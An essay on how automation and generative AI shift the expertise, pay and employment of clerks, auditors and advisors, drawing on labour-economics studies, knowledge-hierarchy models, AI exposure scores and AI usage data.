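They had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort tasks into routine, abstract and manual ones, and agreed with its labels on 89 of the 100 tasks they checked. Routine tasks fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to less than a third in 2018. For every occupation, they calculated how its average expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished. For example, if a job had four tasks with expertise scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3, its average would be 2. Removing the routine tasks would raise the average to 3 if they were the two easy ones and lower it to 1 if they were the two hard ones.

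Pay grew about 5% more per decade for each standard deviation of predicted gain in expertise. The relationship was about equally strong among occupations expected to gain expertise and those expected to lose it. This is the best evidence for the theory's claim about pay, because the prediction uses only information from the start of the period. It also addresses why pay in routine jobs went in different directions.

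The pay effect seems a little too large, though. A predicted gain of 1σ in expertise corresponded to an actual gain of only about 0.04σ a decade. If the whole pay effect came through that small shift, a 1σ gain in expertise would have to nearly quadruple pay, but the direct comparison gives an increase of about 18%. The direct estimate may be too low because the measured task changes are noisy. Or occupations whose routine tasks were hard may have had other problems after 1980. For example, competition from imports could have reduced pay in some factory jobs more than others. Using task lists from 1977 rules out reverse causation, but it doesn't rule out these other problems.

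The evidence on employment is weaker. Across all the usable occupations, there was practically no link between predicted expertise gains and employment. Each one-standard-deviation increase in predicted gains was associated with a 1.6% fall in employment per decade, with a standard error of 4 points. When Autor and Thompson dropped telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators, the estimated fall grew to about 16% and was highly significant.

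They argue that trade and automation had nearly eliminated these four occupations, and that their model doesn't apply to them because it assumes every occupation keeps some work that machines cannot do. That describes the model's limits fairly, but the four also had the largest falls in employment, and choosing which cases to leave out by looking at the outcome makes the remaining result hard to trust. Removing them changed the estimate much less in the earlier comparison, from −5.1% to −5.9%, so the employment pattern doesn't depend entirely on this choice.

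The test excludes typists, mail carriers and bank tellers because all of their 1977 tasks counted as routine, which left no other tasks to score. Typists and tellers are clerical workers, as are telephone operators and office machine operators, so the employment result applies only to clerks who still had other tasks once the routine work was gone. For jobs made up entirely of routine tasks, the older account of displacement seems a better guide.

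### Two departments and the bank counter

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002), a study of one large American bank, is among the best sources on how a job changes inside a firm, which national data don't show. The details here come from their shorter account of the same name, published by the Boston Fed in 2002. In 1994 the bank, Cabot, began photographing cheques and using software to read the amounts. It introduced this technology both in a downstairs department that processed deposits and in an upstairs one that dealt with exceptions, such as overdrafts, stop-payment orders and suspected fraud.

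Each clerk downstairs used to remove staples, type in amounts, add them up and find the error if the total was wrong. Once images could move between desks at almost no cost, managers divided these tasks among different workers. Those who only prepared the paper cheques earned $9.51 an hour, about 5% less than the old all-round clerks. Those who investigated deposits that did not balance earned $11, about 10% more than the old clerks, and the fastest typists made $13.50. The department needed 53 workers per million cheques instead of 67.

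Upstairs, managers did the reverse and combined specialized jobs. Before the change, one clerk handled stop-payments, another overdrafts and a third signatures, so a cheque with several problems could go to all three. The bank gave each clerk 80 hours of training and then responsibility for every kind of problem on a set of accounts. The department went from 650 workers to 470 while handling the same number of exceptions. Most of the remaining clerks moved up a pay grade, and the bank began to recruit college graduates. Average pay for lower-level staff rose from $10.64 an hour in 1988 to $13.50 in 1998. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, pay rose more slowly than prices.

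The upstairs department looks like a small version of the accounting clerks, with fewer people in a harder job that has a higher bar to entry. But the software was not the main reason, since the first 120 of the 180 lost jobs disappeared after the reorganisation and before the imaging system was running. The job became harder because the bank decided to combine tasks, while some other banks bought the same technology and kept their exceptions clerks specialised. Autor and colleagues think the tasks upstairs were worth combining because an overdraft and a stop-payment on one account often have the same cause, whereas removing staples has little to do with finding errors. An occupation's average can hide both outcomes, which is a problem for any study that treats the occupation as one bundle of tasks.

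Bank tellers are the better-known case, largely because the economist James Bessen discussed them in *Learning by Doing* (2015). Cash machines took over the most basic part of the job, and the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40% more in cities, and the total number of tellers rose slightly. Tellers spent less time counting out cash and more selling services and dealing with customers' problems.

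Automating a simple task did not reduce the number of tellers, at least at first. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, and this productivity effect was strong enough to offset the loss of work at each branch. After about 2010, customers moved to online and mobile banking and had less reason to visit a branch, so banks closed branches. According to official figures, there were over half a million tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023. Changes in who could qualify as a teller don't seem to have mattered much in either period.

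### Did the people who stayed get a raise?

Some of these pay changes could be a composition effect. Suppose an audit office has six juniors at $20 an hour and four seniors at $35, so average pay is $26. If three juniors leave, the average rises almost 10%, to $28.57, though nobody's pay has changed. If the office instead hires three more juniors at $20, the average falls to $24.62 without anyone taking a pay cut.

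This objection could apply to both clerk occupations. Accounting clerks may look better paid because the least skilled left, and inventory clerks may look worse paid because so many beginners arrived. Among clerical workers as a whole, the share with a college degree did change, rising from about 10% in 1980 to about 23% by 2018.

Measuring the effect requires following the same people for years, which *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality* (Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran, 2022) does using German social security records from 1975 to 2010. Its main sample is men aged 25 to 54 working full-time in West Germany, in 120 occupations. People entering an occupation earned 21% less on average than those already in it, and people about to leave earned 16% less than those who stayed. Occupations therefore take in many low earners as they grow and lose many as they shrink.

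Average pay in an occupation can hide large changes in demand. Between 1985 and 2010, the number of machine operators in the sample halved while the number of IT experts nearly tripled, yet average pay rose by about 10% in both occupations. Across all 120 occupations, employment growth was unrelated to growth in average pay. But when Böhm and colleagues looked only at people who stayed in the same occupation, they found that pay rose faster in occupations that grew more. Workers in an occupation that doubled in size got raises about one percentage point larger each year than workers in one whose size did not change.

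The estimated pay for a constant amount of skill, called the skill price, rose in growing occupations and fell behind in shrinking ones. Each doubling of an occupation's workforce reduced its average skill by about 12%. About two-fifths of this drop was due to age, since workers who enter or leave an occupation have had less time to learn the job.

The German estimate is an average for men, so it gives only a rough idea of how much composition might matter for the American clerks. If it applied to them, a 32% fall in accounting clerks' employment would raise their average pay by about 7%, even if pay for a given level of skill stayed the same. That is a small part of the 39% rise in their pay but more than half of their 11% gain relative to the average worker. The growth in inventory clerks' employment would lower their average pay by about 17%, which is roughly half of their relative loss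 and more than the 13% fall in the table.

Autor and Thompson's model allows for changes in both the mix of workers and the pay for the job. They tried to separate the two in a footnote and found signs of both, but their data were too imprecise to show how much each contributed. So a change in the mix of workers is only partly a rival explanation. If accounting clerks who were only good at arithmetic left because software did the arithmetic, their departure is part of what the theory predicts.

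The disagreement is about the pay of workers who stayed. Autor and Thompson's account implies that clerks who could already handle the difficult reconciliations became scarcer and could earn more. The German data suggest that people who stayed in shrinking occupations usually got smaller raises than people in growing ones, because the occupations shrank mainly from falling demand. Böhm and colleagues did not measure which tasks disappeared, so some shrinking occupations, perhaps including accounting clerks, could still be exceptions. Checking this for American clerks would require records that follow individuals through the years when the software arrived.

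## When does automating junior work raise the value of senior judgement?

In the models so far, each worker produces alone. But auditors and financial advisors often work in teams, where juniors handle ordinary cases and take difficult ones to seniors. Automating junior work can therefore change what seniors' time is worth even if their own tasks stay the same. Seniors tend to gain when AI does the juniors' simple cases and a senior has to check the results. They tend to lose when AI answers the questions juniors used to bring them, or when lower prices don't attract more work.

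### How many juniors can one expert support?

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a theory of how firms organise knowledge. Training everyone to solve rare, difficult problems would be expensive, so juniors learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert. This arrangement, called a knowledge hierarchy, frees experts from easy work, but the firm can use only as many juniors as its experts have time to help.

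Suppose a junior takes on one problem an hour and can solve a share F of them. Each question to the expert takes up a fraction h of the expert's hour. On average, one junior needs h(1 − F) of that hour, and n juniors need n times as much. The expert has no time left when n × h × (1 − F) = 1, so the number of juniors that one expert can support, called the span, is:

span = 1 / (h(1 − F))

If a question takes six minutes, h is 0.1. Juniors who solve 60% of their problems ask 0.4 questions an hour each, so one expert can support 25 of them. Juniors who solve 80% ask half as many questions, so the expert can support 50. In practice the gain may be smaller, because the remaining questions are probably the hard ones. If they took nine minutes each, the expert could support only 33 juniors.

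A firm with 100 juniors needs four seniors if each supervises 25 juniors, and two if each supervises 50. Unless the firm finds twice as much work, two seniors are surplus. The effect on pay also depends on the amount of work. If each junior brings in $10 an hour more than the junior's own wage, a senior's time is worth $250 an hour with 25 juniors and $500 with 50. Seniors may get part of that increase if there is enough work for all of them. Otherwise they compete for half as many posts.

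*The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) estimated that dividing legal work by level of expertise raised production in American law firms by at least 30%. The lawyer at the 95th percentile earned 4.8 times as much as the median lawyer, but would have earned an estimated 3.7 times as much if lawyers in the same office had not specialised in this way. Garicano and Hubbard call these effects substantial but not dramatic, because legal problems vary a lot and solutions usually have to be tailored to the client.

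AI can increase or reduce the span. The next table uses a hypothetical office that receives 100 problems an hour, 60 of which its juniors can solve.

| | Juniors | Questions reaching seniors | Seniors | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 40 | 4 | 25 |
| AI does the 50 easiest problems | 50 | 40 | 4 | 12.5 |
| AI answers half of the juniors' questions | 100 | 20 | 2 | 50 |

When AI does the easiest problems, half the juniors lose their jobs, but just as many questions reach the seniors. If the lower cost then attracts twice as much work, the office needs eight seniors instead of four. If AI instead answers questions that would have gone to the seniors, the juniors keep their jobs and half the seniors are no longer needed.

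### AI that works alone and AI that only gives advice

The office example leaves out how pay and careers adjust when every firm has the same technology. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a model of a whole economy of knowledge hierarchies. Before AI, people who can solve a smaller share of problems become juniors, and those who can solve a larger share become seniors. AI then arrives as many identical copies, all able to solve the same share of problems.

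Autonomous AI can work on problems without a human and answer people's questions, while non-autonomous AI can only answer questions. The pay figures below come from Ide and Talamàs's equations, with the values behind their charts (h is 0.5 and every level of knowledge is equally common). One unit of pay is the value of a solved problem.

| AI | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
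|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous, solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Only answers questions, solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Only answers questions, solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI that knows as much as a typical junior is good for seniors and, in this example, bad for juniors. The best seniors switch to supervising AI, which is cheap to use, and some of the better juniors become seniors. The remaining juniors have to compete with AI, and they solve fewer problems because the people who help them know less.

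Autonomous AI that knows as much as a senior has more mixed effects. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can now get cheap help with hard problems. The most knowledgeable gain because they can supervise many copies of the AI, each of which seldom needs help. But seniors who know about as much as the AI lose their advantage. Someone who can solve 85% of problems earns about 48% more than before AI if the AI can solve 42.5% of problems, but about 15% less if it can solve 85%. In the first case everyone who used to be a senior gains, and in the second fewer than a quarter of them do.

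A senior who supervises AI earns the span times the gap between the share of problems the senior can solve and the share the AI can. As AI improves, the gap shrinks but the span grows. For someone who can solve every problem, these changes cancel out exactly, which is why the top figure is 2.00 in both rows. Once AI can also solve every problem, the gap is zero and the most knowledgeable people lose too.

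AI that only gives advice shifts the gains towards juniors. It cannot take their jobs, and its advice is free because computing power is plentiful and has no other use in this version of the model. Demand for seniors' help falls. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power goes unused. The most knowledgeable people always do at least as well with autonomous AI as with advice-only AI.

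These results depend on there being more work than people and AI together can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy where computing power exceeds the available work. In that economy, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it cannot solve. Ide and Talamàs also assume that AI recognises when it has failed and asks for help. That assumption seems to fit auditing poorly, because a wrong answer in an audit can look just like a right one.

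### Prediction and judgement

Ide and Talamàs rank people by how many problems they can solve. *Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) instead divides decisions into prediction (working out what is true or likely) and judgement (deciding what to do about it). In its example, a rain forecast is useful only to someone who knows how much they mind getting wet and how much they dislike carrying an umbrella. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016) argues that cheaper prediction would make medical diagnosis more frequent and so raise demand for judgement about treatment. Economists call two inputs complements when one becomes more valuable as the other becomes cheaper.

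Suppose a financial advisor forecasts whether clients will run short of money in retirement and is right 70% of the time. Acting on a correct forecast is worth $10,000 to a client, and acting on a wrong one costs $4,000, so acting is worth $5,800 on average. If AI raises the accuracy to 90%, the average rises to $8,600. For an advisor who can find a suitable plan for 90% of clients, the value produced per client rises from $5,220 to $7,740. For one who can find a plan for only half of them, it rises from $2,900 to $4,300. The difference between the two advisors grows from $2,320 to $3,440 per client.

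Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, use the term "payoff judgement" for this ability to turn a prediction into a suitable action. They now think it doesn't always complement AI. People put in less effort when they have a good tool. If an advisor stops checking a client's details, the forecasts could be less accurate than before, and the tool would then be worth less to people with good payoff judgement.

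Opportunity judgement, the ability to notice what else is worth doing, always gains value in their model. Suppose that after examining each account, an audit partner has an 80% chance of spotting another worth examining, and a colleague has a 50% chance. On average, the partner will examine four more accounts and the colleague one more. If a tool doubles the value of each examination, it also doubles the difference in value between the partner's work and the colleague's.

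The tool substitutes for a third ability, implementation skill, such as doing the calculations or writing clearly. People who are weak at this gain the most. If people differ enough in implementation skill, pay gaps therefore narrow at first, then widen once the tool is good enough that differences in judgement matter more. Agrawal and colleagues cite a university debating experiment by Roldán-Monés that fits this pattern. An AI tool helped weaker debaters make clearer arguments, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. However, the experiment did not measure judgement directly, and debating is very different from auditing.

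Judgement in this sense also differs from seniority. A junior auditor who is good at spotting suspicious accounts would gain, while a partner who mainly writes good reports might not.

Firms can automate judgement too if they can decide in advance what to do about each prediction. An investment firm might set a rule that software sells shares whenever they exceed 60% of a client's savings, so nobody has to make that decision again. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) found that in complicated situations the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether better prediction makes such automatic decisions possible. They wrote in their 2018 book that only humans provide judgement, but by 2025 they had accepted that generative AI provides some too.

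### When is senior time scarce?

Seniors gain from automation only if there is more demand for their time than they can meet. Suppose a senior financial advisor works 1,600 hours a year and spends ten on each client, six preparing and four talking. If AI reduces the preparation to one hour, the advisor can serve 320 clients instead of 160. If suitable clients are waiting, the advisor's income could nearly double. If every suitable client already has an advisor, half of the advisors' capacity is surplus, and they will probably compete by cutting fees.

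Audit partners may be more at risk of this, because cheaper audits don't create many more companies to audit. But clients or regulators might ask for more thorough audits, which would use up some of the time saved.

Senior time also becomes less scarce if AI enables more people to do senior work, as in the earlier example of paralegals and attorneys. This is the main danger to seniors from AI that gives advice.

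When senior staff's time is scarce, automation can make the tasks that still need them more valuable, as with the lawyer freed from document review. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) call such tasks bottlenecks in *O-Ring Automation*. A partner's approval is a bottleneck if the firm can't issue the audit report without it.

### Who checks the machine's work?

AI that can make mistakes also creates checking work, which is one of the clearest ways that automating junior work can increase demand for seniors. In the invented office, AI did the 50 easiest problems and four seniors answered the juniors' questions. If a senior has to spend three minutes checking each of the AI's 50 answers, the office needs another 2.5 seniors, even with no more clients.

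However, juniors may be able to do the checking. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm where juniors check and correct the simple work that AI does, and seniors help them with hard problems. The last row of the next table applies the paper's equations to the office, assuming that checking and correcting AI's answer to a problem takes 40% as long as solving it.

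| Who checks the AI's 50 problems | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 4 |
| Seniors | 50 | 6.5 |
| Juniors | 70 | 1.4 |

When juniors do the checking, the firm needs fewer of them, so it can afford to hire more knowledgeable ones. These juniors can solve 86 of the 100 problems, compared with 60 for the previous juniors, and they ask far fewer questions. In the extreme case, AI is so good and reliable that the firm has no separate seniors. Expertise is still just as necessary, but the firm hires only people who can solve every problem, and they do the front-line work.

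Checking can also keep seniors busy when AI answers juniors' questions. In this version of the model, juniors cannot tell whether an answer beyond their knowledge is right, so a senior has to check it. Suppose each check takes two minutes, and one answer in six is wrong and leads to the usual six-minute conversation. Each AI answer then takes three minutes of senior time on average. If AI answers half of the 40 questions, the office needs three seniors instead of four.

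Senior help is now cheaper, so the firm saves money by hiring less knowledgeable juniors than before. In Xu and colleagues' model, the new juniors can solve only 45 problems unaided. They ask more questions, so the office ends up needing 4.1 seniors. Demand for seniors falls later, as AI answers more questions and makes fewer mistakes.

Xu and colleagues find that the span first narrows and then widens in every arrangement they study, but their formulas don't guarantee this. When AI helps juniors, the span narrows first only if the juniors could solve more than half of their problems before AI. When AI does the juniors' simple work, it narrows first only if they could solve less than half. Even then, the number of seniors needed for a given amount of work doesn't rise, because the span narrows only through the loss of juniors. The model uses a fixed pay scale, so it predicts how many seniors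 a firm wants but not whether a senior with a given level of knowledge will earn more.

Checking must also be quicker than the work it replaces. If a senior takes six minutes to check an answer that would have taken six minutes to give, the firm has no reason to use AI for that question. Some audit judgements may be like this, since a partner may have to work through most of an estimate again to be sure it is reasonable.

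### What if AI can do the checking?

If a firm could trust AI to check AI, it would need seniors only for problems that neither system could solve. The office in the example would not need the 2.5 extra seniors. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think human checking will remain scarce for some time, because computing gets cheaper much faster than people get better at checking. They expect pay to shift towards people who can verify AI's work and people who accept liability for it.

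They also warn that AI checkers produce false confidence because a checker can share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose AI makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 audit files. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves five. A second copy of the same AI might misread the same contracts in the same way and catch only ten, leaving 40 mistakes in files that everyone believes have passed a check. A partner still has a valuable job if they know this can happen, but may otherwise approve the files without looking.

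Firms may not pay for checking even when it is needed. Catalini and colleagues argue that using unchecked AI can be profitable when the firm keeps the savings and other people bear most of the losses from mistakes. For example, an advisory firm might send clients AI-written retirement plans that no senior advisor has reviewed. If the plans are bad, clients may not find out for twenty years. An audit partner's review is less likely to be dropped, because the partner is personally responsible for the audit and has more to lose by skipping it.

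Legal responsibility could keep a human in the job even after AI becomes better at checking the work. If the law still required a partner's signature but AI did all the checking, clients would be paying the partner more for accepting blame than for judgement, and the partner's wealth or insurance might matter more than long experience.

Seniors may also help to automate their own work. When a partner corrects an AI system's mistakes, the corrections can become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse": experts have good reasons to turn what they know into data, even though the data make them easier to replace.

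## Does present-day AI take the simple part of these jobs or the expert part?

Present-day AI takes some of the simple part of these jobs and some of the expert part, so its effect on them is harder to predict than the effect of the software that took over clerks' arithmetic. People tend to use AI for work that needs more education than the average task. But managers are more willing to use it instead of hiring someone when the work is simple, and in late 2026 the best models still fall short of skilled staff on many complete professional tasks.

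A hypothetical auditor has five equally important tasks, each scored for the expertise it needs: matching invoices to payments (2), collecting confirmations of bank balances (2), testing a sample of transactions (3), judging whether an estimate of bad debts is reasonable (4) and deciding whether the accounts as a whole could mislead investors (5).

| What AI takes over | Scores of the tasks left | Average expertise |
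|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.2 |
| The two simplest tasks | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 |
| The two hardest tasks | 2, 2, 3 | 2.3 |
| Matching invoices and judging bad debts | 2, 3, 5 | 3.3 |

AI automates 40% of the tasks in each of the last three rows. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts higher pay and lower employment, relative to other jobs, if AI automates the two simplest tasks, and the opposite if it automates the two hardest. In the last row, the average difficulty of the remaining tasks barely changes and the hardest task remains, so about as many people qualify as before. Employment and pay would then depend mainly on demand.

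### Rating what AI could do

Many exposure scores follow a method that Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock published in 2023. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, use a version of it. A task counts as exposed if generative AI could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task gets one of three labels:

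- E0: AI would not save that much time, or would make the work worse.
- E1: an off-the-shelf AI tool is enough.
- E2: an off-the-shelf tool is not enough, but it would be with some extra software built around it.

The usual score counts the second kind of exposure as half:

exposure = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

If the auditor's two simplest tasks are E1, the middle one is E2 and the two hardest are E0, exposure is (2 + 0.5) / 5, or 0.5. It is still 0.5 if the two hardest tasks are E1 and the two simplest are E0, so the score doesn't show whether the simple tasks or the hard ones are more exposed.

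A task also gets the same rating whether AI halves the time it takes or does all of it. An auditor who tests transactions twice as fast with AI still does that task, so a high score may mean augmentation, automation or a mixture. Most scores apply to a whole occupation, so a trainee and a partner get the same one. The scores rely on O*NET's task lists, which the US government updates for each occupation only about every five years.

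### Recording what people do with AI

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tracks what its customers use AI for in a regular Economic Index, which matches samples of conversations to O*NET tasks. The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), also sorts conversations into five types. In the two that count as automation, the user hands over a task and either takes the result or asks for corrections. In the three that count as augmentation, the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn.

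On the Claude website, augmentation made up 56% of conversations in January 2025, 52% that November and, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, 53% in February 2026. Companies that connect their own software to Claude mostly automate. *Economic primitives*, a January 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), finds that office and administrative tasks grew by three percentage points in three months, to 13% of this business traffic. These tasks included managing email, processing documents and scheduling, which are familiar parts of a clerk's or assistant's job.

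For an exercise in the same edition, based on Autor and Thompson's work, Anthropic trained a model to estimate how many years of schooling each task requires, then removed the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Those tasks required 14.4 years on average, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. After they were removed, the remaining work in most occupations was less skilled.

Travel agents, for example, would lose expert tasks like planning tours and working out the cost of a trip, but keep simple ones like printing tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose simple tasks like sales records and rent reviews, but keep expert ones like loan applications and negotiations with architects. Anthropic notes that Autor and Thompson's framework might predict lower pay and more jobs for travel agents, and higher pay and fewer jobs for property managers.

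This is the most direct evidence that AI reaches the expert part of jobs, but it probably overstates how much of that part will disappear. A task enters the data when some people use Claude for it, and the exercise then assumes that workers no longer do it at all. Schooling is also a rough measure of expertise, since an electrician connecting wires to a circuit breaker needs expertise but not many years of school. Early users also had unusually skilled jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users signed up and programmers moved to other products, the average wage for the kinds of tasks on the website fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90.

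Counting tasks can also mislead, because some take up much more of the working day than others. People bring only two of a data-entry worker's nine tasks to Claude, but one of them, reading documents and typing in what they contain, takes up most of the day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. That task is the routine core of the job. AI can also do much of the work that takes radiologists the most time, interpreting images and writing reports, but this is the expert core of their job.

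Claude's success rate fell only a little as tasks got harder. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded in 70% of conversations that required less than a high-school education and 66% of those at college level. Success fell more with task length. In the business traffic, it dropped from about 60% for tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. These figures come from models that are now a year old, and users probably avoid many tasks they expect Claude to fail.

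Usage records don't show whose job a task belonged to. A conversation about reconciling accounts could come from a bookkeeper or from a shop owner who no longer employs one. The choice of product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic (2026) found in its June edition that the typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges, while the typical session in Claude Code, a tool for longer independent work, took a single instruction.

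Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than the recorded use of AI in their occupations and lower than the ratings of what AI could do. Recorded use may therefore understate exposure, and the ratings may overstate it.

### Are senior jobs more exposed than junior ones?

Wang and colleagues scored individual job advertisements, so jobs of different rank in the same occupation could get different scores. They sampled 9.4 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model identified the tasks in each advertisement and another rated them. Tasks that need specialised skills counted double.

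| Rank in the posting | Not exposed (E0) | Exposed with existing tools (E1) | Exposed with extra software (E2) | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 45% | 31% | 24% | 0.43 |
| Intermediate | 51% | 27% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Senior | 22% | 38% | 40% | 0.58 |

Senior postings were the most exposed on average, which seems to contradict the common view that AI mainly does junior work. But the averages cover the whole economy, so part of the gap between ranks may reflect differences between shop and office jobs. In two of the paper's examples, a junior shop assistant's job scores 0.07 and a senior technical consultant's scores 0.87. The averages therefore don't show that an audit partner is more exposed than an audit associate. The intermediate group is also a catch-all for the 87% of postings that did not clearly state a rank.

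About half of the difference between the senior and junior scores comes from tasks that need extra software, so that half depends on employers building or buying it. Some senior duties are also hard to rate. For example, the consultant's advertisement includes helping to improve the way the team develops software. The model labelled this E2, but it isn't obvious what halving the time for it would mean.

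In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than first-year workers did. They were especially likely to say that AI could not build trust or manage people. Experienced workers may overestimate how hard they are to replace, but the two results can both be right, because Wang and colleagues measured whether AI could halve the time a task takes, while the survey asked whether AI could do the task alone. AI may be able to speed up more of the work of experienced workers than of new ones, even if it can replace less of it.

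A job's exposure can also change when its employer changes the tasks involved. Average exposure fell slightly after ChatGPT came out, from 0.404 to 0.389. From the third quarter of 2023, nearly two-fifths of the movement in exposure came from changes to the tasks in comparable jobs, and most of the rest came from changes in which jobs employers advertised. Employers seem to be dropping some tasks that AI can do, or at least no longer mentioning them. A lower score doesn't show whether those tasks were easy or hard.

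### Why it matters how exposure is spread

Two occupations with the same average exposure to AI can fare differently even if their tasks are equally hard. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that employers want fewer workers in an occupation when its tasks are more exposed to AI on average, but more workers when the same average exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

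Workers can lose less when AI's effect is concentrated in one task than when it is spread across all of them, because they can move their time to other tasks. Suppose an hour of an auditor's work is worth $50 on any of five tasks. If AI reduces that to $40 on every task, the auditor can't avoid the loss by switching tasks and produces $40 an hour. If AI instead makes an hour of human work on one task worth nothing and leaves the other four unaffected, the average drop across the five is also $10, but the auditor can spend the time on the other four and still produce nearly $50 an hour. This works only if there is more of the other work to do and the employer lets the auditor do it.

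In simplified form, Hampole and colleagues' result is:

change in pay ≈ −A × m + (B/β) × V

Here m is the average improvement in the technology across an occupation's tasks, and V is their variance, or how unevenly the improvements are spread. A and B are positive when AI is a close enough substitute for labour. β (beta) measures how quickly extra time on one task becomes less productive. The lower β is, the more workers gain from being able to shift time between tasks. Employment changes in the same direction as pay because the model leaves out changes in who qualifies.

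To test this, Hampole and colleagues used 58 million LinkedIn profiles of people at publicly traded companies. They looked for people who described applying AI at work, extracted about a million uses and compared the wording of each with O*NET's task descriptions. For example, one JP Morgan employee's work on forecasting fraud and credit risk closely matched the tasks of credit analysts.

Companies may adopt AI where staff are scarce, which would distort a simple comparison. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each company's use of AI from the number of AI specialists at the other companies it usually recruited from. A rise of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of the company's workforce by about 14%, while a rise of one standard deviation in the spread of exposure increased it by about 8%. Better-paid occupations tended to have more of both, so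 the two effects partly cancelled out. Companies that used AI also grew faster, which offset more of the loss.

The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older systems that make predictions. Generative AI can help with writing, calculation and research in the same job, which may leave workers fewer tasks to move to.

AI can change how much expertise a job requires only if it affects some tasks more than others. If it speeds up all five of the hypothetical auditor's tasks equally, the average expertise required stays at 3.2 and the same people qualify. When exposure is very uneven, workers may be able to shift their time to other tasks, but whether they can do the remaining work depends on which tasks AI took over.

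### What would managers hand to AI?

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested this choice in an experiment with managers of 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Each manager imagined that their firm permanently needed more capacity for work that entry-level employees usually do. For about half the managers, chosen at random, this work was standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. For the rest, it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

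The managers rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average for simple work was 3.21, slightly above the middle of the scale. For complex work it was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for differences between the firms and managers, which put it slightly below the middle. Many managers still had not ruled out using AI instead of a junior hire for complex work.

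Both versions describe junior work, so the experiment separates a task's difficulty from the worker's rank. It suggests that firms would remove the simple part of entry-level jobs first. Managers also rated human review of AI's output as more important for complex work, but only by 0.15 points, because their rating for simple work was already 4.32 out of 5.

Before reading the scenario, most of the managers said they expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. About 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees, and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced employees, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10.1% expected to hire more. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with steadier or mixed revenue. Some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made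 anyway, and none of the answers was binding.

The experiment is compatible with heavy use of Claude for skilled work, because an accountant can ask AI about a difficult tax question even if the firm isn't willing to do without the accountant. Anthropic's data only partly support this explanation. In the June edition, people stayed more involved in tasks from better-paid occupations, taking about one and a half times as many turns per conversation as they did for tasks from the worst-paid group. But in the January edition, automation was about as common for tasks that needed a lot of education as for those that needed little.

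### How far does AI reach in late 2026?

Commercial AI products can now do much of the simple part of office work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. OpenAI also demonstrated it completing a Form 1040, the standard American income tax return. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

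The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Generative AI doesn't master tasks in order of difficulty the way machines do in Autor and Thompson's model. It can beat most experts at a self-contained problem and still make mistakes when it has to use several ordinary programs. The last row of the auditor's table, in which AI takes one easy task and one hard one, may therefore be more realistic than the cases in which it takes only one kind.

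In accounting, AI already works on long and fairly specialised tasks. OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra* reports that Basis, a startup that builds AI agents for accountants, found that the model finished a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time OpenAI's previous model took. OpenAI is describing its own customer's results, and the figure compares the speed of two models. An accounting firm would also need to know how many errors were left and how long an accountant took to find them.

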